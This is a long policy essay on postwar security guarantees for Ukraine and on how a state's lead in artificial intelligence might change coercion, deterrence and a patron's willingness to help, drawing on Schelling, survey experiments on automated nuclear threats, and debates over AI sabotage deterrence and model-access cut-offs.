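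On 19 November 2026, Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, said in Berlin that Trump was ready to give such a guarantee and take it through Congress, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. He added that Russia was comfortable with the idea. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, rejected even "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine. He was willing to discuss guarantees "in one way or another", but only after Ukraine accepted that it would never join the alliance, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine must rule out NATO membership before discussing security guarantees, Russia says* (2026). Kushner still called Russia's willingness to talk "a major step forward", according to DeCamp's *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026). No Russian official has publicly accepted anything like Article 5.

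American negotiators have privately ruled out sending troops to Ukraine or setting up bases there after the war, and Zelensky has told allies he does not understand what an American commitment would mean without either (Zadorozhnyy, Rushton and Powers, 2026, *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*). Kushner also wants any guarantee to be unlikely ever to be used (Zoria, 2026, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*). Every guarantor hopes for that, but if it were a condition for giving the guarantee, the United States could not make a promise to Ukraine whenever Russia looked dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the American approval process, which reportedly requires consent from both Congress and Russia, could delay or prevent the guarantee, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

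The European plan is more specific. It comes from the Coalition of the Willing, a group of more than 30 countries led by France, Germany and Britain. In the Bundesregierung's *Joint Statement* (2026), published after the Berlin meeting, the leaders of those three countries and Ukraine listed what the guarantees "could include" once a ceasefire begins: long-term military aid, a European-led force with American support, and a US-led ceasefire monitoring mission. They also proposed that the guarantors legally commit, "subject to national procedures", to help restore peace if Russia attacks again.

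The Ukrainians have since become more hopeful. On 30 November Zelensky discussed "concrete options" in Kyiv with General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands NATO and American forces in Europe. Arakhamia, the Ukrainian negotiator, said afterwards that the American idea was "much clearer" (Reuters, in Chronicle.lu, *Ukraine's Zelensky Discusses Security Guarantees With Top Nato Commander*, 2026). Nobody has published the options. After the online meeting of 4 December, the participants said they were "fully aligned" and called on Russia to agree a date for talks (Prime Minister's Office, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, 2026).

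### What Article 5 leaves open

NATO's Article 5 requires each ally to help a member that is attacked, but only by taking the action it "deems necessary, including the use of armed force". An ally could therefore decide that sending ammunition is enough without clearly breaking the treaty.

Allies trust Article 5 mainly because American troops are stationed in Europe, a joint command has plans for defending each member, and the allied armies train together every year. An American president can still weaken the promise by casting doubt on it. Asked about Article 5 in 2025, Trump replied, "Depends on your definition", as Euromaidan Press recalled.

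An "Article 5-like" promise would copy the loose wording of NATO's Article 5 without the troops and plans behind it. Its drafters would have to name the guarantors and settle whether one must act if the others refuse. They would have to define an attack, since Russia began in 2014 with soldiers it denied were its own and might next time begin with drones or sabotage. They would also need to say who decides whether Russia started the fighting, and which land the promise covers, because Russia claims territory that Ukraine still holds. The most important detail is the minimum each guarantor would do, and how soon. Zelensky also wants the promise to last "forever, or at least for decades", well beyond Trump's term.

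### How a promise changes the patron's choice

In Schelling's game, a patron should stand firm as long as the probability of disaster is below 1/(1 + X), where X is how bad the disaster would be. A promise to stand firm adds a penalty, C, for giving way, which raises the limit to (1 + C)/(1 + X).

The patron in the earlier example, for whom X was 99, could accept a risk of only 1 per cent. If breaking its word would mean a loss of 9, it can accept 10 per cent, the same as the attacker's limit. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate what a guarantee has to do. It must make inaction worse for the patron, reduce the risk of acting, or settle the response before anyone is frightened.

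RAND's *In Ukraine, Is the U.S. Promising Too Much?* (2025) warns that if the United States gave Ukraine an Article 5-type commitment and did not honour it, allies in Europe and Asia would doubt their own guarantees. That risk is a good reason for Washington to be careful about promising, but it is also the main reason Russia might believe the promise, because a guarantee that the United States could break without consequences would not be credible.

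### NATO membership

If Ukraine were in NATO, all the other allies would have to respond to an attack on it. Failing to act would harm them more than under any other arrangement, because Estonia and Poland would conclude that their own protection was worthless too. Fear of nuclear war could still lead allies to respond with just arms and sanctions, which Article 5 allows, particularly if Russia took only a small piece of land.

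France, Italy and Britain support admitting Ukraine to NATO, according to an account of the Berlin meeting that Zadorozhnyy and his co-authors obtained. But every member has to agree, and accession takes time. Finland joined about 11 months after applying, and Sweden almost 22 months after. Russia would have a strong incentive to attack Ukraine during such a gap.

American negotiators have reportedly considered a plan under which Ukraine would hand over the rest of the Donbas in return for full membership, according to h.ua. If Ukraine withdrew before its membership was ratified, it would give up fortified towns it could not easily recover, and a single parliament could still block it from joining.

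### Foreign troops

The coalition's force would patrol the air and sea, put some soldiers on land and help rebuild the Ukrainian army. About 2,800 troops from 11 countries, including 1,100 from France, took part in the coalition's autumn exercise in Poland, according to h.ua. Even a force several times larger could not stop the Russian army by itself. The force's purpose would be to make any Russian attack on Ukraine risk war with the countries that sent troops.

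Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* uses the small Western garrison in Cold War Berlin to explain how troops can make a guarantee credible. The soldiers could not have held the city, but their deaths would have made it very hard for their governments to respond only with a protest. If Russia killed French and British soldiers in Ukraine, France and Britain would have to choose between fighting and openly retreating. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, though far fewer than Russia.

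Fear of nuclear war could lead governments to station their troops in the far west of Ukraine, where Russia could avoid them, or to withdraw them when Russian forces began to mass, as the United States withdrew its trainers in February 2022. The force would therefore be more credible if these governments publicly committed to keeping it in Ukraine during a crisis and stationed some of it where an invader would have to pass.

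The force also depends on the United States, which has the satellites, transport aircraft and reserves that Europe lacks. But the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in February 2025 that Article 5 should not cover European troops in Ukraine. Diplomats and officials also worried before the Berlin meeting that the coalition had lost leadership and momentum, according to NV's *Europe fears Trump-Putin deal on Ukraine could undermine Coalition of the Willing* (2026).

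### A ratified treaty

A treaty would not itself put troops in Russia's way, so each guarantor's leader would still have to decide how to respond after an attack. Doing nothing would damage them more politically than breaking an informal pledge, because their parliament would have approved the promise and the public would know its terms.

Trump gave Qatar a weaker kind of promise in October 2025, when he signed an executive order under which the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security. An article in Lawfare proposes similar wording for an armed but neutral or non-aligned Ukraine. A president can issue such an order in a day, but the next president can revoke it as quickly. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so ratification would show that both parties backed the guarantee. Democrats take control of Congress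 in January 2027 but would still need many Republican votes to ratify one.

Even a ratified treaty can be ended or contain only weak commitments. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 after giving a year's notice. The law firm White & Case (2026) compared possible models for Ukraine and found that two American treaties from the 1950s, one with Australia and New Zealand and the other with several countries in South-East Asia, were weaker than NATO's Article 5. They essentially required members to consult, and to act only if an attack endangered their own peace and safety. Under similar terms, a government afraid of nuclear war could easily decide that an attack on Kharkiv did not endanger its own peace and safety.

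The European phrase "subject to national procedures" creates a similar opening. Germany's parliament, for example, has to approve sending soldiers into combat. If it voted only after an attack, it would be voting under Russian nuclear threats. Parliaments could reduce this danger by approving a minimum response in advance.

### Automatic sanctions and arms

Sanctions are the easiest response to automate. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The European Union could similarly agree that sanctions on Russia would return after an attack unless every member voted to stop them. At present, one member can block the renewal of sanctions.

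With such a rule, inaction would leave the sanctions in force. Fear of nuclear escalation would have little effect, because sanctions involve no contact with Russian troops. But Russia invaded in 2022 despite repeated warnings of severe sanctions and has fought on under them for years, so the threat of their return would probably not be enough to deter Russia.

Arms deliveries are harder to automate because somebody has to pay for the weapons and release them. In a proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Ciaramella wanted patrons to write several years of aid into law. White & Case similarly recommends an arrangement like the American one with Israel, which would make deliveries to Ukraine less dependent on political disputes in Washington. Congress would still have to approve the money. In June 2026 it took a tentative step towards new weapons for Ukraine. Shedd (2026), in *The Ukraine Support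 Act sends a strong signal*, welcomed the step as a signal, although it would not itself send any weapons.

If a law had already provided the weapons, a frightened president would have to stop a delivery openly instead of quietly failing to start one. He could still stop it, as Trump did in March 2025. Weapons stored in Ukraine's own warehouses before an attack are the safest from such a halt.

### A large Ukrainian army

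Ukraine is the one country certain to respond to an attack on Ukraine. It would lose its independence if it did not fight back, and Russian nuclear threats have not stopped it from fighting since 2022. According to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said in December 2026 that the most important guarantee was "we ourselves", although he also wanted commitments from others. A Washington think tank calls its version of this idea "armed nonalignment" and considers it more durable than a vague American promise, according to Kyiv Post's *Trump’s ‘Article 5-Lite’ for Ukraine Is Dead End, New Report Warns*.

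Ukraine cannot pay for such an army alone. NATO allies have pledged €70 billion in military support for 2026 and at least as much for 2027, but their voters may see less reason to continue this support in peacetime. If Ukraine ran short of interceptors in a long war, its backers would again have to decide what to send while fearing nuclear escalation. Large stockpiles would delay that decision, possibly long enough for Ukraine to defeat the first assault.

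### Why the strongest terms are the hardest to agree

Zadorozhnyy and his co-authors see the main problem in the talks as this mismatch: Moscow may refuse guarantees strong enough to satisfy Ukraine, while those that Washington and its allies will offer may be too weak to deter another invasion. The Ukrainian site vlasti.net reports the Institute for the Study of War's finding that Russia has consistently rejected guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5, foreign troops and continued Western arms supplies.

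One explanation for Russia's objection is that it wants to be able to attack again, since a guarantee would do Russia little harm if Russia meant to keep the peace. But Russia might also object because it sees Western troops in Ukraine as a threat, and Ryabkov said that Moscow was discussing guarantees mainly in terms of its own security. Ukraine's patrons could test this second explanation by offering limits that make the force less useful for attacking Russia, such as a ban on long-range missiles and on bases near the border. If Russia still refused any force, the first explanation would look much more likely.

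The European plan also unintentionally gives Russia a veto. The troops would arrive only after a ceasefire, so Russia can keep them out by continuing the war. Friedman and Kavanagh argue that pursuing guarantees will prolong the war and delay a settlement. They have a point about any condition that Russia must accept. But Ukraine's patrons can fill Ukrainian warehouses, fund its army and pass sanctions laws during the war without Russia's agreement. Russia would then have less to gain by refusing a ceasefire in order to keep Ukraine weak.

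### Would they fight next time?

RAND also objects that Washington's refusal to fight for Ukraine so far weakens any promise to do so later. Putin might decide that the promise was a bluff and test it. Most of the reasons for the refusal would remain, since Russia would still have its nuclear arsenal and care more about Ukraine than the United States does.

A government's past reluctance to defend a country doesn't always predict what it will do later, though. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949 and left the country outside the defence line it described in January 1950, then went to war to defend it that June. It has kept troops there since the 1953 armistice, and North Korea has not invaded again. The comparison with Ukraine is imperfect because North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 1950.

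The best reply to RAND is that troops already in Ukraine would face a different choice from the one outside armies faced in 2022, when helping Ukraine would have meant attacking Russian forces. If British and French soldiers were there before Russia attacked again, their governments would only have to keep them in place. Russia would have to attack them, and would bear more of the responsibility for starting a war between nuclear powers.

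This is persuasive but far from certain. In May 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage after NATO air strikes, and the danger to these soldiers made their governments more reluctant to bomb. Small, lightly armed units spread across Ukraine could make their governments hesitate for the same reason. The force would need the means to defend itself and orders to shoot back.

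The reply also supports the European promise much more than the American one. Under the terms reported in November, no American soldiers would be in Ukraine if Russia attacked, so the president would face almost the same choice as Biden did in 2022. In *The Disconnect in Kushner’s “Article 5-Like” Security Offer for Ukraine*, Fried (2026) thinks Kushner's outline could work but that the administration's own actions are undermining it. Washington could make its promise more believable by stationing even a few thousand troops alongside the Europeans, but it has ruled this out.

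## What changes when the coercing power leads in AI

The Russian threats that made Western governments cautious were nuclear, and Russia did not coerce Ukraine through a lead in artificial intelligence. Any lesson from the war about an AI-leading power is therefore drawn by analogy. An AI-leading power here means a state whose access to advanced AI gives it a large military, economic or intelligence advantage over others.

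The argument has four premises: the attacker can threaten harm that the patron will not risk, the attacker cares more about the target than the patron does, the patron therefore rations its help, and the target cannot make up the difference by itself. The war provides evidence for the first three and partial evidence for the fourth, because Ukraine builds its own long-range drones but cannot replace American interceptors. Nobody has yet seen a state use a large AI lead to coerce another, so most claims about how AI would change these premises are inference.

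The United States and China develop the most advanced AI models, and both have nuclear weapons. The natural case to examine is therefore an attacker with nuclear weapons and an AI lead. But many non-nuclear states also depend on the United States as a patron, and a patron's AI lead creates a different danger for them.

### Harm the patron will not risk

Russia's nuclear arsenal helped keep NATO's armies out of Ukraine even though Russia had no lead in AI, so a nuclear-armed attacker can already make this kind of threat. An AI lead might add more to threats meant to stop arms deliveries or make Ukraine yield, which worked poorly for Russia.

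A lead in AI could make nuclear war less bad for the attacker. In Schelling's game, an attacker for whom nuclear war was 9 times as bad as success was good (X = 9) could accept a risk of up to 1/(1 + X), or 10 per cent. If AI helped it destroy or shoot down enough of the patron's missiles to halve the damage it expected, X would fall to 4.5 and its limit would rise to 18 per cent. The patron's limit would stay at 1 per cent. The attacker might then take steps that Russia has avoided, such as bombing supply depots on NATO territory.

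*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers breakthroughs that would prevent the United States from responding to an attack. Washington could adapt its forces, but only slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. An adversary that used AI to speed up its research might find a way to defeat the submarine before it went to sea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that AI could threaten the command and control system leaders use to order a launch, although it could also improve that system's defences.

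In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He thinks even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people, would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

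A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how sure of success an attacker would have to be. A first strike pays only if

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0

where π is the chance of destroying the opponent's arsenal, *V* is the value of the prize, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbouring country is worth 10 units to the attacker, retaliation would cost it 1,000 and the attempt would cost 1. The attacker would need a chance of success above 99.1 per cent. An AI system that raised the chance from 10 to 90 per cent would be a spectacular achievement, and the strike would still be a terrible bet.

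The same paper argues that a race to AGI is more dangerous than a nuclear standoff because the loser would have no credible way to retaliate. This assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, and Fearon disputes that assumption. On present evidence he has the better argument, since nobody has shown how software would find and destroy every submarine and mobile missile at once.

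Fearon says that a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This is more reassuring for nuclear-armed patrons than for the non-nuclear states they support, such as Ukraine. If the attacker and the patron remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, the patron still has the reason it had in 2022 to stay out of the fighting, and the attacker can use its better conventional forces on the target.

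Leaders might also act on a mistaken belief about AI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do. Miles Brundage warns that a state expecting a rival to neutralise its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. A patron worried about its own deterrent could well become more cautious about a distant war, though this is a guess about psychology.

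### Nuclear threats carried out by a computer

Better evidence exists about a use of AI that does not require a lead. A leader could announce that a computer will launch a nuclear weapon if an opponent crosses a red line. This resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, because the leader gives up some control over the final decision. A computer does not factor in the ruin a launch would cause unless someone has programmed it to.

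During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the system could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether an aggressor could use a fully automatic system to keep others from helping its victim.

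In three experiments in Britain, participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear use, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one version, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

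In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought a nuclear launch was more likely than not if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Participants | Date | Perceived chance of a launch if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross it |
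|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant change |
| 117 members of parliament | October 2024 | No statistically significant change | About 9 points lower |

The later experiments used milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The MPs put the chance of a launch at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent when humans kept control and 39.1 per cent when the system was automatic. They were less willing to defy the automatic threat, although they thought it barely more likely to end in a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the decision-maker. The MPs may also have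 thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the danger was unprecedented.

These results are a modest warning for patrons. A survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, and an attack on Estonia, a NATO member, differs from one on a country without a guarantee. The participants also knew for certain that the system was on, which a real attacker would struggle to prove without letting its enemies inspect its launch computers. Explicit threats also worked against Russia in the first experiment, making people see it as more dangerous and want to spend more on defence. Members of the public, but not MPs, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

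### How much each side cares

An AI lead does not make an attacker care more about its neighbour. Russia's interest in Ukraine comes from geography, history and Putin's ideas about both, none of which depends on computing power.

AI could, however, make some targets more valuable to their patrons. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, so the United States would lose far more if China took Taiwan than if Russia took Ukraine. By Schelling's reasoning, Washington should accept more risk to protect Taiwan. A country less important to the AI industry would not get this benefit, and its patron might even save scarce weapons for a more important one.

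The target may also have more to fear from giving in. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses foreign governments' fear that the United States might get powerful AI well before anyone else and use it to destroy their countries' independence ("trampling"). A state that expects this has little reason to accept a limited demand, because the attacker would have a larger advantage when it made the next one. This is the problem of assurance that Schelling described and Russia's broken promises created in Ukraine.

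*Demonstrating Restraint* discusses ways an AI leader could reassure others, including writing respect for sovereignty into the rules its models follow and using hardware that prevents certain capabilities. Foreigners would want to check that these limits were real. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, explain that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Without inspection, an AI leader's pledge of restraint would be hard to distinguish from the assurances Ukraine received in 1994.

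### Capabilities that are hard to show or to see

A state can test a nuclear weapon and still make more, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one does to a city. A cyber weapon is harder to demonstrate. If an attacker proves that its AI can switch off a patron's electricity, engineers may find the flaw and repair it, but without proof the patron may not believe the threat. An untested AI threat could therefore frighten a government less than a nuclear one. This is an inference from how such weapons work, and no crisis has tested it.

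Uncertainty could still make a patron hesitate, as it did in Ukraine. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, argues that a long period in which states can only guess at each other's abilities would be more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. Western governments could watch for Russian warheads leaving storage, but an AI model that has learned to break into military networks need not be moved. A patron would so have less evidence that a threat was a bluff, and less warning if it was real.

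Mueller points out that an attacker could keep cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening punishment. But secrecy is more useful for carrying out attacks than for making threats. A hidden capability is most useful at the start of a surprise attack, when the attacker no longer needs to persuade anyone.

### Aid in months, a campaign in days

The war lasted long enough for Ukraine's patrons to spread their decisions on weapons over many months and watch how Russia reacted. If an attacker could win in a week, the patron would have to make one decision without first seeing how the attacker reacted, and the target would have to fight with whatever it already had.

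Russia planned to win within days in 2022. AI might help with such a plan in the first hours of a war, by choosing targets, coordinating large numbers of drones and disrupting the defender's communications, but better software would not have widened the roads north of Kyiv or made the people of the city accept an occupation. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* predicts that a government with powerful AI would have much more advanced weapons and make decisions in real time. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, cites James Johnson's argument that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make the reasoning behind them opaque, which would undermine careful signalling. These are forecasts, and Russia's experience is a reason to doubt any plan for a very short war against a large country, though a small country would be at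 greater risk.

Speed could also favour the defence. Crews need months to learn a new tank, but a patron can share intelligence or open access to an AI model in minutes if the target's army already has compatible systems. This help would be less conspicuous than a shipment of tanks, so a nervous patron might give it more readily.

The target's ability to make up for missing aid is harder to predict. Ukraine compensated with cheap drones against an army whose technology was broadly similar to its own. An attacker with much better AI might adapt its jamming and air defences within days of meeting a new design. But useful AI can also spread quickly, because anyone can run a model once its developer has published it. A target does not need to match the attacker if it can make an invasion slow and expensive.

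### Stopping a rival before it gains the lead

A patron might prefer to prevent a dangerous lead. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, considered how states might do so in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly all cognitive tasks. According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of the paper, they argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an advantage nobody could overcome. Before that happened, capable states would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project.

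The three men call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a model's training and extend to physical attacks on data centres. They think fear of sabotage could discourage every side from trying to seize a monopoly, if governments take steps to keep the arrangement stable.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on rivals observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its inventors acknowledge. A government could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project. Wildeford is also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

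Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), are more sympathetic to deterrence, but they think it could only slow AI development, not stop it for good. They also worry about escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

Leaders might also be unwilling to order an attack. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges this possibility but argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably enforce restraint on others. Ukraine offers some evidence that they might not. NATO refused to attack Russian air defences even to stop the bombing of Ukrainian cities. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres in peacetime would be at least as dangerous, and a patron would do it only if it thought its own survival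 was at stake. Defenders of MAIM believe leaders would see superintelligence as a threat of that kind. The main dispute is whether they would see it in time.

MAIM could also work as intended and still leave a non-nuclear state exposed, because an AI lead big enough to overrun a weak neighbour might be much too small to alarm a superpower. The weaker state might be more willing than its patron to sabotage the attacker's AI projects, as Ukraine was when it attacked Russian radars and bombers, but it would have to reach data centres deep inside the attacker's territory.

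Some researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country leads in AI. Their advice is for a superpower, but a smaller state has even more reason to prepare for an attack it cannot prevent.

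### When the patron leads in AI

A patron that leads in AI can pressure its partners without threatening to hurt them, by withholding models, computing power or the intelligence that AI helps to produce. The best evidence that such a cut-off can work as coercion is Washington's suspension of intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, less than a week before Ukraine made a concession.

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off access to AI models too. The Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by turning off both models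 for every customer.

The administration said it feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it relaxed the remaining controls, and Fable became available worldwide again. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

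Allies had no special protection. During the ban, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026) relayed a report that Washington would not give the models to the other G7 members. Human Events is a partisan outlet and the report is secondhand, but it fits the wording of the order. *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, says that the United States also asked AI companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. IPPR now considers it a realistic possibility that Britain will lose access to critical systems.

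In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the story, includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

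Washington gave a security reason for the ban and did not publicly ask any foreign government for a concession in return for lifting it, so this was not coercion of an ally. The episode is evidence that the United States can cut off foreign users almost overnight. The claim that it would do so to make a country at war accept a peace deal is an inference from the 2025 intelligence suspension.

Cutting off access to an AI model could disrupt more of an army's work than its commanders expect. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, advised companies that controls of this kind can apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model. An army might lose translation, maintenance planning and drone video analysis on the same morning because all three programs relied, perhaps without its officers' knowledge, on one model in another country.

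A cut-off would also hurt the patron. The June order deprived American customers of the models as well, and it reduced foreign trust in American suppliers. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that the brief shutoff has increased Europe's desire for its own AI. But an order aimed at one small country would do the patron much less harm than a worldwide ban, so commercial interest alone is poor protection for a state like Ukraine.

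### What a non-nuclear state could arrange beforehand

A state that may face an attacker that leads in AI, or depend on a patron that does, can prepare in several ways. Some are much better supported by evidence than others.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles inside the country | The war ends before aid arrives | Ukraine fought off the assault on Kyiv before its patrons approved most heavy weapons |
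| Domestic production | A patron limits how the target can use weapons | Ukraine's own drones have hit refineries that its patrons wanted it to spare |
| AI on computers the state controls | A foreign supplier cuts off access | Inference from the cut-offs of 2025 and 2026 |
| Coalitions of middle powers | Dependence on a single supplier | Proposals, with little practical test |

Stockpiles matter most if the war is short. They should include interceptors, ammunition, drones, spare parts and computer chips. The state should scatter them, because an attacker with good AI and many satellites would probably find a large depot. Shells remain useful for decades, but an enemy may learn to jam a drone within months, so it makes sense to store fewer finished drones and more of the parts and tools needed to modify them.

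Domestic production frees a state from its patron's rules, but only if the factories already exist when the war begins. Even Ukraine, which had years to build up its industry, needs foreign engines and money. A factory that relies on one imported part gives the supplier a veto, like the one Washington had over Britain's Storm Shadow.

An army's AI system is safe from a remote cut-off only if the army has its own copy of the model, runs it on computers in its own territory and can maintain it without the supplier. The army also needs electricity and spare chips. Such a model will probably be weaker than the best American one, but it may still be worth having. Suppose a foreign model is worth 100 units in a crisis and the local one 60. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the supplier will cut off the foreign model, relying on it alone is worth 70 units on average, while having both and switching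 to the local one after a cut-off is worth 88.

These numbers are invented, and the chance of a cut-off would differ between peace and war. A patron that fears escalation is most likely to withhold a service when the target needs it most. If the chance rose to 60 per cent, the foreign model alone would be worth 40 and the pair 76. An army can learn how much it depends on foreign services by disconnecting them for a day during an exercise and seeing what stops working.

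Few states can afford to build advanced models alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China in AI, but that middle powers can keep some real choice about technology if they work together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about what a middle power is, but in AI debates the term usually means a fairly rich or influential country other than the two AI leaders.

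The group Europe2031 wants European governments to offer American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks for building data centres in Europe in return for access to the best models. The policy writer Anton Leicht suggests combining Europe's industrial data and expertise with American models. Caffarra (2026) attacks both plans in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She thinks closer integration with American AI companies would leave Europe more dependent on them.

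Caffarra's objection is serious for a state worried about coercion. A data centre on European soil gives the host state some influence, since it could cut off the power or seize the machines. But seizing them would not give it a working model if the American owner had kept control of the software. Access would be much safer if the agreement let the host keep a copy of the model that it could run without the owner. American companies and the US government would be reluctant to agree to that, because a copy abroad is easier to steal and impossible to recall.

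A coalition that built or bought its own models would avoid this problem but might face another that Ukraine knows well. If every member had to agree before anyone could use the models in a war, an attacker could block their use by frightening just one member. Ukraine got Storm Shadow missiles because Britain did not need Germany's permission to send them. Members of an AI coalition could avoid such a veto if each kept a full copy of the model and the right to share it with a country under attack.
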